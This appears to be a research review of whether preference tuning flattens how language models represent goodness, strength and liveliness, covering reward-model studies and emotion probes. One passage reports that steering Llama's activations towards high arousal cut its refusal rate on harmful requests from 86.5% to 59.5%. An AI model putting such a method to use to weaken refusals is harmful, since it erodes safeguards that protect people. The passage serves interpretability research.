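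A reward model's last layer has only one output. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head, so the score is one weighted sum of the final activations. Two answers whose final activations differ only at right angles to the direction of those weights get the same score, however much they differ in strength.

### From a score to new probabilities

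In RLHF, developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from where it started. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the starting model's probability, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

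The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of diverging. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to the alternatives by about 7.4.

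DPO starts from the same solution and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

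Training on preferences might favour a single axis because each comparison is a judgment of better or worse, the scores put thousands of these judgments on one scale, and tuning moves the model along that scale. Evaluation is the affective dimension closest to "better" and the one people agree about most, so the scale should largely track it. If it does, the reward never depends on whether the model distinguishes a strong bad act from a weak one. Over many updates, the network might use its good–bad direction for more and more of its output, and the weights that once kept potency and activity separate might drift or come to serve other functions.

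### A toy model with three dimensions

The exact solution can show how much of this follows from the objective itself. Suppose a model's possible answers to a prompt follow a three-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve) in evaluation (E), potency (P) and activity (A), each with mean 0 and variance 1. As in people, better answers tend to be somewhat stronger and livelier, with a correlation of 0.3 between E and P and 0.1 between E and A. P and A are uncorrelated.

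Suppose the reward is E itself, with $\beta = 0.5$. This is the most extreme case for collapse, because potency and activity add nothing to the reward. Tuning multiplies the density by $e^{2E}$. For a Gaussian, this leaves the covariance matrix unchanged and moves the mean by the covariance matrix times the vector of slopes (2, 0, 0), which here gives (2, 0.6, 0.2). The typical answer becomes much better, a little stronger and slightly livelier, but the answers vary as much as before in all three dimensions, so gentle and forceful answers are just as far apart.

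An answer can be too cheerful, so a realistic reward would not always rise with E. It might instead peak at some target level $t$, as in $r = -\tfrac{c}{2}(E-t)^2$, where $c$ is the curvature of the peak. If $c/\beta = 4$, tuning multiplies the density by $\exp(-2(E-t)^2)$. Multiplying two Gaussian curves adds their precisions (the inverses of their variances), so the precision of E rises from 1 to 5 and its variance falls to 0.20. Only 9% of potency's variance ($0.3^2$) depends on E, and only that part shrinks, so potency's variance becomes $0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.20$, or about 0.93. Activity's variance becomes about 0.99.

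| Reward | Variance of E | Variance of P | Variance of A | Correlation of E and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Rises with E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Peaks at a target level of E | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Peaks at target levels of both E and P | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| $0.25 \times E \times P$ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.01 | 0.76 |

When the reward depends only on goodness, the ideal objective removes variety in evaluation long before it removes variety in potency or activity. With a target level of evaluation, evaluation loses 80% of its variance, potency about 7% and activity less than 1%. The correlation between evaluation and potency also falls by half, so potency becomes harder to predict from evaluation, which is the opposite of rating collapse. Without standardising, the participation ratio drops from 2.81 to 2.37, which could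 be mistaken for a collapse, but the dimension that has shrunk is evaluation. After standardising, the ratio rises to 2.96.

Tuning narrows potency substantially only if the reward depends on it. The fourth row adds an equally sharp reward peak for potency, as if annotators disliked both timid and overbearing answers, and potency then shrinks as much as evaluation. Disagreement among annotators could also produce such a peak. Suppose half the annotators like forceful answers best and half like gentle ones best, and each group's score drops off quadratically away from its favourite. The average of the two scores peaks at a middling level of force that neither group likes best, and tuning would concentrate the answers there. If the two groups' scores were instead linear in force, with equal and opposite slopes, they would cancel and potency would keep its full variance.

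The last row comes closest to the claimed collapse. Its reward is high for answers that are good and strong or bad and weak, and low for the other combinations. The correlation between E and P rises from 0.30 to 0.76, so evaluation predicts 57% of the variance in potency, up from 9%. Annotators who liked stories with powerful heroes and feeble villains might produce a reward like this. They would have to prefer these combinations of goodness and strength, because a one-number score doesn't automatically favour them.

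### Where real training could depart from the ideal

The toy model concerns the answers to one prompt, and says nothing directly about activations. The exact solution does give a reason to expect a model to keep its internal distinctions. For any two answers,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

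If a blunt answer and a mild one earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as before tuning. Those odds vary with the prompt, so a model that could no longer tell blunt from mild could not reproduce them, and the KL penalty would count against that loss.

This protection depends on $\beta$. Raheja and Pochhi state that without the KL penalty, all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring answer. In the toy model with a target level of E, countless answers tie for the highest score, so potency still keeps 91% of its variance as $\beta$ approaches zero. But real reward models give almost every answer a slightly different score, so very strong optimisation would leave a single answer, with no variation even along the good–bad axis.

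The Gaussian also assumes the dimensions are linearly related, but very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing. Pushing answers towards extreme goodness could therefore raise their arousal more than a correlation of 0.1 implies. A reward that penalised anything unpleasant could remove many of the high-arousal unpleasant answers.

A further assumption is that training reaches the ideal solution, and DPO in particular may not. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, the loss improves as much as if the chosen answer's had risen by 3 and the rejected answer's had stayed the same. When both answers become less likely, the lost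 probability goes to other answers, which may be stronger, weaker or duller than either. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred answers ended up with almost no probability.

Training can also stall. In DPO, each pair's influence on the weights shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rise relative to the starting model. Yang and colleagues show that this can leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one, even though the loss has fallen. The ideal RLHF solution can also leave the worse answer more likely, for a different reason. Suppose the starting model is 20 times as likely to give a mild answer as a blunt one, and the blunt answer gets 1 more point of reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the blunt answer's relative odds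 by 7.4, so the mild answer is still 2.7 times as likely. A tuned model's tendency to give mild answers may therefore come from the starting model.

The mix of answers in the preference data matters more for DPO than for RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, need data covering everything the model might say, while methods that generate new answers during training, such as RLHF, need data covering only what the best model would say. If few comparisons contain forceful language, DPO has little information about how to treat it.

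These departures all happen in a network that uses the same weights for many kinds of text. An update that makes a kind answer more likely also changes other answers, and it may change both evaluation and potency if their directions overlap. The objective doesn't determine the size of this side effect, which depends partly on whether training uses a good–bad direction the model already has. Researchers have approached that question with models rewarded in mazes.

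### What reward models score highly

The collapse argument also assumes that the reward mostly tracks evaluation. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. The researchers then compared the scores with two lists of words that human experts had rated as positive or negative.

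More positive words scored higher when the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever, but negative words scored higher when they asked for the worst. The reward therefore measured how well a word answered the question, not how good the thing it named was. Many tokens were bad answers to both questions and a few, such as "depends", were good answers to both, so the two sets of scores weren't exact opposites. In one Gemma-based model, "pathologist" scored −9.25 as the greatest thing ever, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. Both are poor answers, though few people would rate the two as equally bad.

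The link between "better" and the evaluation axis is weaker when annotators judge an answer by how well it fits the prompt. A villain's speech can be an excellent answer to a request for one, and if the reward model scores it highly, training encourages the language model to retain its ability to express cruelty and menace. The link is stronger where annotators object to unpleasant content whatever the prompt. In some of Christian and colleagues' longer searches, answers that stressed how subjective the question was scored especially well when the question was about the worst thing, which suggests such a tendency.

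For the positive question, the scores of eight of the ten models were also more sensitive to differences in sentiment among positive words than to equal differences among negative words. For the negative question, this pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators which answer is better, and never which is worse, makes a reward model less discerning about harmful text. If so, it would give *murderer* and *coward* similar low scores. The scale would then lose detail at its bad end, but the underlying network might still distinguish the two words by strength.

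The nearest evidence on potency comes from a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which examined agency and communion, two dimensions psychologists use to describe values. Agency words such as "success", "skills" and "capability" concern individual goals, and communion words such as "love", "friends" and "relationships" concern ties to others. Agency resembles potency but is narrower. The researchers scored 263 such words on 54 variants of the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions.

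Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst-thing questions. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. For the positive questions, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The single score therefore still distinguished agency from communion among words that nearly everyone regards as good.

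Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the models' original training on text, where the same split already appeared in word probabilities. They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data and tracked the scores. The gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". With around 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small, but a gap with reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen remained. Preference training moved the Llama and Gemma models towards a common mixture of agency and communion, with no sign of removing either.

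This doesn't directly test affective meaning. The agency and communion word lists are not matched for evaluation, and the sentiment lists have no scale for strength or liveliness. A direct test would take words with human ratings on all three EPA dimensions, score each word as an answer to several questions, and regress the score on E, P, A and the product of E and P. A large coefficient for E alone would match the second row of the toy table and predict little damage to potency. A large positive coefficient for the product would be more worrying. The questions would have to vary, because the worst-thing question alone can reverse the sign of E's coefficient.

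### What the preference labels contain

Several studies show what separates chosen from rejected answers in the labels that reward models learn from. *SEAL*, an early one, used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each text had, then regressed a small open reward model's scores on these features. Before the reward model was trained on this dataset, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other features being equal. Afterwards, they scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence raised scores by 1.40 points before training and 0.81 after. Positive sentiment also raised scores, and where the model disagreed with human choices, rewriting texts in a more positive tone often increased the disagreement. After training, the model still scored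 the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs.

However, positive sentiment seems to explain little of what people chose in that dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports nearly the same distribution of sentiment for chosen and rejected answers, with slightly more joy and love in the chosen answers and slightly more anger in the rejected ones. The two findings are compatible, because a feature can raise the score when everything else is equal and still be a poor guide to which answer won. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) predicted human choices from 23 interpretable features, including truthfulness and empathy, with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. The single score blends many qualities, and the good–bad feel of the words is only one of them.

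In some datasets, developers discard information before training starts. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, contains separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version for DPO reduces them to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* reports that two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 such pairs, while a scorer trained for safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. Where helpfulness and safety conflicted, the labels mostly favoured helpfulness. But all four original ratings measure ways for an answer to be good, so reducing them to one label discards distinctions within "better" and is little evidence of whether a model can still tell strong from weak.

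Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues come closest to measuring the three affective dimensions separately in preference data. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), they had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, then compared these marks with human choices. Their strength measure multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean people tended to choose the answer with more of the trait. In the table, a friendlier tone roughly stands for evaluation, confidence for potency and enthusiasm for activity.

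| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| More confident statements | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The relative importance of the traits varied between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, confidence mattered more than friendliness. In MultiPref, which uses recruited expert and non-expert annotators, friendliness mattered more than confidence. In PRISM, whose conversations concern controversial topics and values, the two mattered about equally. All three affective traits mattered less than response length.

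These figures are rough. When two people labelled 101 of the Arena comparisons, they agreed on which answer was more confident in only 67% of the cases where both thought confidence was relevant. Replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeller changed GPT-5.1's measured confidence, relative to GPT-4o, from −0.12 to 0.44. Confident answers also tended to be factually correct, so people may have chosen them because they were right. Still, the data don't support the idea that people reward only a pleasant tone.

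Other research on reward models treats strength and liveliness as biases to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with separate tests for assertiveness and sentiment, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes a correction for reward models that prefer exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". These preferences could push a tuned model towards one confident, upbeat manner. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025 had this manner, and Findeis and colleagues found it more enthusiastic than the version Meta released in almost every comparison, with a strength of 0.95. The comparison can't establish whether Meta tuned the experimental version to win votes, but if it did, the tuning made the answers livelier. In the toy model, that would be a shift in the mean of activity, and the spread around that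 mean would need to be measured separately.

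## Do tuned models still represent strength and liveliness?

Tuned models represent more than good and bad: several teams have also found a direction for liveliness, although it explains less of the variation than the good-bad direction and is harder to extract. The evidence for strength is thinner, partly because most studies of emotion in language models measure only valence and arousal. The few that include strength or dominance do not control for how good or bad a word is, so a word could score as strong merely because it is good.

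### Word vectors in Gemma 3

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for all three dimensions in Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They studied the embedding matrix, the table of fixed word vectors that the first layer takes as input.

The human ratings came from the large American survey. Of its 360 words, 301 are single tokens in the models' vocabularies. The researchers kept 28 of the survey's 40 scales, dropping those that nearly duplicated other scales, had very noisy ratings or had too few antonym pairs. They compared each word's position on the 28 antonym axes with its average human rating. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

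The models' scales correlated with one another less strongly than people's did, though in much the same pattern. If the models had little besides a good–bad axis, these correlations would be stronger than people's. Across all pairs of scales, the correlations in Gemma 3 12B correlated at 0.82 with those in the survey. The cosines between the axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations. Many pairs of axes were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Gemma's correlations may be weaker than people's partly because of noise, since a word's vector also carries information about things like grammar.

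The first three principal components explained 40 to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales, whereas they would explain only 11% if the scales were unrelated. They explained more of it in the survey than in the models. The table shows which scales and words stood out on each component.

| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | bad–good, sick–healthy; *fraud* and *thief* against *graceful* and *peace* | bad–good |
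| Second | passive–active, slow–fast; *lazy* and *soft* against *sword* and *army* | blank–colourful, bland–savoury; *plain*, *slow* and *base* against *spicy*, *fiery* and *charming* |
| Third | *plain*, *chair* and *box* against *tornado*, *child* and *puppies* | calm–excited, slow–fast; *calm* and *slow* against *rapid* and *danger* |

The first component is evaluation in both columns, and the third is roughly activity. The second separates weak things from powerful ones in the survey but dull things from vivid ones in Gemma, where Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy". So none of Gemma's three leading components clearly matches potency.

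This is weaker evidence of a loss than it may seem, because the order of the components depends on the choice of words and scales. Potency could be in the fourth component or spread over several. The survey's own potency component is also not clearly about potency, since the scales that load most heavily on it concern activity. The researchers identified it from the words at its two ends.

The embedding matrix is also only the first step in the model's computation. Tuning could leave it almost unchanged while altering later layers, so even embeddings that matched people perfectly would not rule out a loss in those layers.

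### Hidden states in Llama and Qwen3

Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the analysis inside the network, with all 360 words and 32 scales. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, about 30% of the way through, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through. The axes correlated with human ratings at more than 0.8 for the best scales and more than 0.3 for the worst. Correlations were slightly higher in the smaller model. Qwen3 1.7B and 32B gave similar results.

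In an analysis of the words' positions on the 32 axes, the first three components explained more than 70% of the variance. In an analysis of the axes themselves, they explained more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with 9% for axes at right angles to each other.

Words' scores on two axes can overlap much more than the axes themselves do, because the words vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two axes have a cosine of 0.2 because they share one direction, and the words have six times as much variance along that direction as along the rest of each axis. The words' scores on the two axes would then correlate at 0.6. So even if a strength axis has a small cosine with a good–bad axis, words' scores on the two can be strongly correlated.

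The 70% figure is higher than the 40 to 55% for Gemma's word vectors, but this may not mean that dimensions merge as text passes through the layers. The two studies used different models, words and scales. The hidden-state vectors are also averages over four prompts, which removes noise that would otherwise spread the variance over more components.

Kozlowski and Boutyline report high canonical correlations between the models' first three components and people's, for all three pairs of directions. With 32 scales, two unrelated sets of three components would typically have canonical correlations of around 0.3, so chance alone would not produce this result. The second and third components matched poorly when compared one at a time, probably because the models divide strength and liveliness between those two components differently than people do.

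This is the best evidence so far that something like potency survives in hidden states. If the models' axes had contained nothing corresponding to potency, at least one of the three canonical correlations should have been low. But canonical correlations don't depend on scale, so the differences in potency could still have become much smaller.

### Pushing a word along one axis

Both papers also tested whether the angles between axes affect the models' answers. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers scaled an axis to 35% of the length of a word's vector, added it to that vector, and then restored the vector's original length. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word, and measured how the probabilities changed. When they moved *winter* towards *beautiful*, for example, the model also became more likely to call winter kind.

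In the Llama and Qwen3 experiments, Kozlowski and Boutyline made a similar push at one middle layer. They applied it only where the rated word appeared in the prompt, so it could not directly make a particular answer more likely. They give the example that moving *piano* towards *beautiful* could also make it softer.

In both studies, the spillover onto another scale was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. This is partly a matter of geometry. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word's vector by 35% of its length along one also moves it by about 10% along the other. The experiments also show that the later layers turn this incidental movement into a change of rating, so the overlap between axes affects what the model writes.

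For the most closely aligned pairs, the spillover averaged about 10 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B and was smaller in the larger Gemma models. It was also much smaller in Llama 70B than in Llama 3B, but the effect on the intended scale was only about a tenth as large. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer, and that its axes are not necessarily more independent.

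If strength had fully merged with goodness, pushing a word towards *strong* would change its kindness rating about as much as its strength rating. The graded spillover suggests that most scales are still distinct. Running the same experiment before and after preference tuning could test whether tuning merges the two dimensions. If it does, the spillover from strength onto goodness would grow as a share of the effect on strength. Using this ratio would account for the possibility that the tuned model is harder to steer overall.

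### Liveliness in emotion vectors

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) started from emotions instead of antonyms. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations over the matching comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments to get an emotion vector. They then looked for directions among these vectors that would reproduce the model's own valence and arousal ratings of the 27 emotion names.

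In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the first principal component matched valence at up to 0.89. No single component matched arousal at more than 0.54, but a weighted sum of several reached 0.87, and the same approach raised the match with valence to 0.97. The arousal figures for Qwen3 8B and 14B were 0.79 and 0.81. Replacing the models' ratings with human ones raised the arousal figures in all three models, to 0.95 in Llama. Arousal therefore seems to be present but spread over several components, so a study that checks only the second will underestimate it.

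A weighted sum can fit ratings of 27 emotions partly by chance. Ten columns of random numbers would on average explain 38% of the variance in 27 ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6. A harder test was to place 44,728 single words on the same axes and compare their positions with human ratings. In Llama, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

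However, another method finds much more arousal information in isolated words. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built axes from the model's output matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model can produce. Each axis is the average vector of the 50 words with the highest human ratings minus the average vector of the 50 words with the lowest. On 300 other words, the arousal axis of Llama 3.1 8B correlated with human ratings at 0.79. The test favoured a high figure, because the researchers chose words for which one of the three dimensions was especially prominent. Even so, the gap between 0.23 and 0.79 is large enough to show that a weak arousal result can come from how researchers built the axis.

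The text used to build the axis also matters. Van der Ben and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then swapped the stories between the models. Axes built from Gemma's stories matched human arousal ratings better in both models, at up to 0.45, so the difference probably lies in the writing. The match for valence depended much less on which stories were used, peaking between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

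The same imbalance appears in models that process images as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of emotion vectors with two sets of human ratings. The first component correlated with valence above 0.8 in 14 of the vector sets, but the second correlated that strongly with arousal in only four. Each vector set has six emotions, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

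### Is arousal only extreme valence?

A second dimension in a plot of emotions does not always represent liveliness in its own right. For each pair of emotions, Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell the two apart using a model's activations, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They then mapped the emotions in two dimensions, preserving these distances as well as possible. They did this for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

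In all three models, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Their arrangement agreed with human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. But this test scores valence and arousal together, so a layer could pass mostly because it matches the valence ratings.

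The V has a similar problem, because a model with only a good–bad axis and some measure of intensity could produce it. If an emotion's height on the map depends only on its distance from neutral, the V is a single good–bad line with a bend in it. Choi and Weber also used Isomap, a method that measures distance along a curved surface. It straightened the V into a line from negative to positive emotions, which preserved the emotions' nearest neighbours better than an ordinary one-dimensional map did.

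Pairs such as anger and sadness are more informative because both emotions are unpleasant, but anger is much higher in arousal. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Sun, Yan and colleagues found anger and excitement towards one end of the arousal axis, and sadness and relief towards the other. A bent good–bad line would not produce this arrangement, because each end of the arousal axis has both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion.

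Their steering experiments partly support the same conclusion. The researchers pushed Llama's activations along each axis while it answered 130 neutral prompts, and a separate model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Pushing arousal up raised the arousal rating by 0.50 and barely changed valence. Pushing valence up raised valence by 0.75 but also raised arousal by 0.49, and pushing valence down raised arousal by 0.22. The model can therefore become livelier without becoming more positive, but it also becomes livelier when pushed towards either extreme of valence, a pattern also found in human ratings of words.

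The arousal direction also affects how often the model refuses requests. On a benchmark of harmful requests, Llama normally refused 86.5% of the time. A moderate push towards high arousal lowered this to 59.5%, and an equal push towards low arousal raised it to 93.5%. Valence had less consistent effects across benchmarks, and random directions had almost none. Sun, Yan and colleagues attribute much of this to individual words. Typical openings of a refusal, such as "I can't", lie further towards the calm, unpleasant side than openings such as "Here", so a push towards low arousal makes the model more likely to begin a refusal, and a push towards high arousal makes it less likely. The effect on refusals shows that a direction other than good–bad influences the output but, given this explanation, it is not evidence that the model weighs how agitated a situation is.

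Choi and Weber found a participation ratio of about 17 for the distances between only 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B. The ratio is high mostly because of how they measured distance, which weakens its apparent conflict with the idea of collapse. Their classifiers separated the average pair of emotions with more than 90% accuracy, so nearly all the distances were similar, and 20 points that are all equally far apart spread their variance evenly over 19 dimensions. The ratio shows that the emotions are easy to tell apart, but it provides little information about whether they differ in strength or liveliness.

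### The evidence on strength

The most direct figures on dominance come from Liu and colleagues, who tested six models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models' dominance axes correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for valence and 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal. In the two models where the researchers checked the angles between the axes, those built from English words were close to perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.19.

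How much of this result reflects strength depends on how closely valence and dominance correlate in the test words. If human ratings of the two correlated at 0.5, a score that correlated with valence at 0.8 and reflected nothing else would correlate with dominance at 0.4, well below all six models. If the ratings correlated at 0.8, the same score would reach 0.64, and valence could explain most of the result. The small cosines suggest that the dominance axis doesn't just copy the valence axis, but words' scores on two axes can correlate even when the axes barely overlap.

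Dominance axes sometimes turn out to be largely good–bad axes. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) predicts human ratings of English words from their positions in a semantic space. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The words at the high end of the dominance axis included *wonderful*, *fantastic* and *exceptional*, and those at the low end included *dreadful*, *plague* and *crippling*, so a powerful villain would be hard to place on it. The ratings themselves may have caused this overlap, because the study used those by Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, in which valence and dominance are closely related.

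Liu and colleagues found a little evidence that dominance can move separately from valence. Using Qwen 2.5 0.5B, they compared the same positive word in sincere and sarcastic sentences. Sarcasm lowered the word's valence by 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its dominance by only 0.07. If the two axes were interchangeable, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts.

Two other studies report dominance in activations. Liu and colleagues cite *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) for directions in hidden states that resemble valence, dominance and arousal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the assigned emotion, and selected the features whose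 activity changed most, separately for valence, arousal and dominance. But if the high-dominance emotions were also more pleasant than the low-dominance ones, some of the features selected for dominance would represent valence.

Some evidence comes from research on competence, which is somewhat like potency. Psychologists often describe impressions of people by warmth and competence. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) tested whether probes could recover a model's impression of a prompt's writer from its activations. At the best layers, the probes' F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy from 0 to 100, were 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. Classifiers that used only the words in the prompt scored almost 20% higher on warmth than on competence, so the activations seem to add information about competence that is hard to get from the words alone. But competence is also a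 good trait, so a probe for it may partly detect goodness.

Size is closer to potency, since it is part of Heise's potency scale. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) trained probes to classify 128 abstract and 256 concrete words as big or small, and a Mistral model did poorly. A probe could classify the concrete words from facts about physical size, which have little to do with feeling. The abstract words are a better test of affective meaning, but 64 big and 64 small words are few for training and testing a probe with thousands of inputs.

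Existing data are enough to test strength with evaluation held fixed, because the American survey has human ratings for all 360 words and Kozlowski and Boutyline have computed the words' positions on every axis. Without such a test, the weaker of the existing correlations could come from evaluation alone. For example, if people's strength and goodness ratings correlated at 0.4, an axis that tracked only goodness, and correlated with it at 0.8, would still correlate with strength at 0.32.

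### Which of these models had been tuned?

Evidence about tuned models has to come from models that have actually been tuned, and the papers are not equally clear on this point.

| Study | Models | Stage of training, as described | Strength or dominance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Instruction-tuned | Yes |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 | Not stated | Yes |
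| Sun, Yan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 | Instruct version for Llama | No |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B, Gemma 4 E4B | Instruction-tuned | No |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B | Instruct version for Llama only | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models from four families | Not stated | Yes |

Kozlowski and Boutyline don't say whether their models were tuned. They formatted their prompts as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests tuned versions, but a base model can also continue such text. The omission matters because their canonical correlations are the best evidence for potency in hidden states.

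The label "instruction-tuned" also doesn't specify whether a model was preference-tuned. Choi and Weber note that Llama 3 70B's instruction tuning included optimisation on human feedback, and Meta's other Instruct releases combine the same stages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can have a separate arousal direction after preference tuning. The evidence for potency is weaker. Gemma 3 is the only model in the table with both a stated tuned status and strength ratings, and none of its three leading components clearly matched potency.

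A clear potency direction in a tuned model would rule out a complete collapse, but the direction could still be weaker than it was before tuning. An unclear direction might have been just as unclear in the base model, so tuned models need to be compared with their base models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) finds that arousal is the second component, behind valence, in an untuned Gemma model, so the same ranking in a tuned model would not by itself show that tuning caused it.

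## What changes in these representations between the base model and the tuned one?

Tuning seems to change the representation of valence and arousal only slightly. In the most detailed comparison so far, valence became a little clearer after tuning and arousal a little less clear. Collapse would produce changes in this direction, but these were small, and much of the arousal information may have moved to another component. No published study seems to have made the same comparison for strength, although the literature is growing fast and one could have been missed. Most of the evidence on strength comes from general research on how tuning changes a model's activations and weights.

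### Valence and arousal in Gemma 2

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares Google's Gemma 2 base models with their instruction-tuned versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran the same 205,200 short stories through all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories to depict 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. Because every model received the same plain text without chat formatting, neither formatting nor differences in the models' own writing could affect the comparison.

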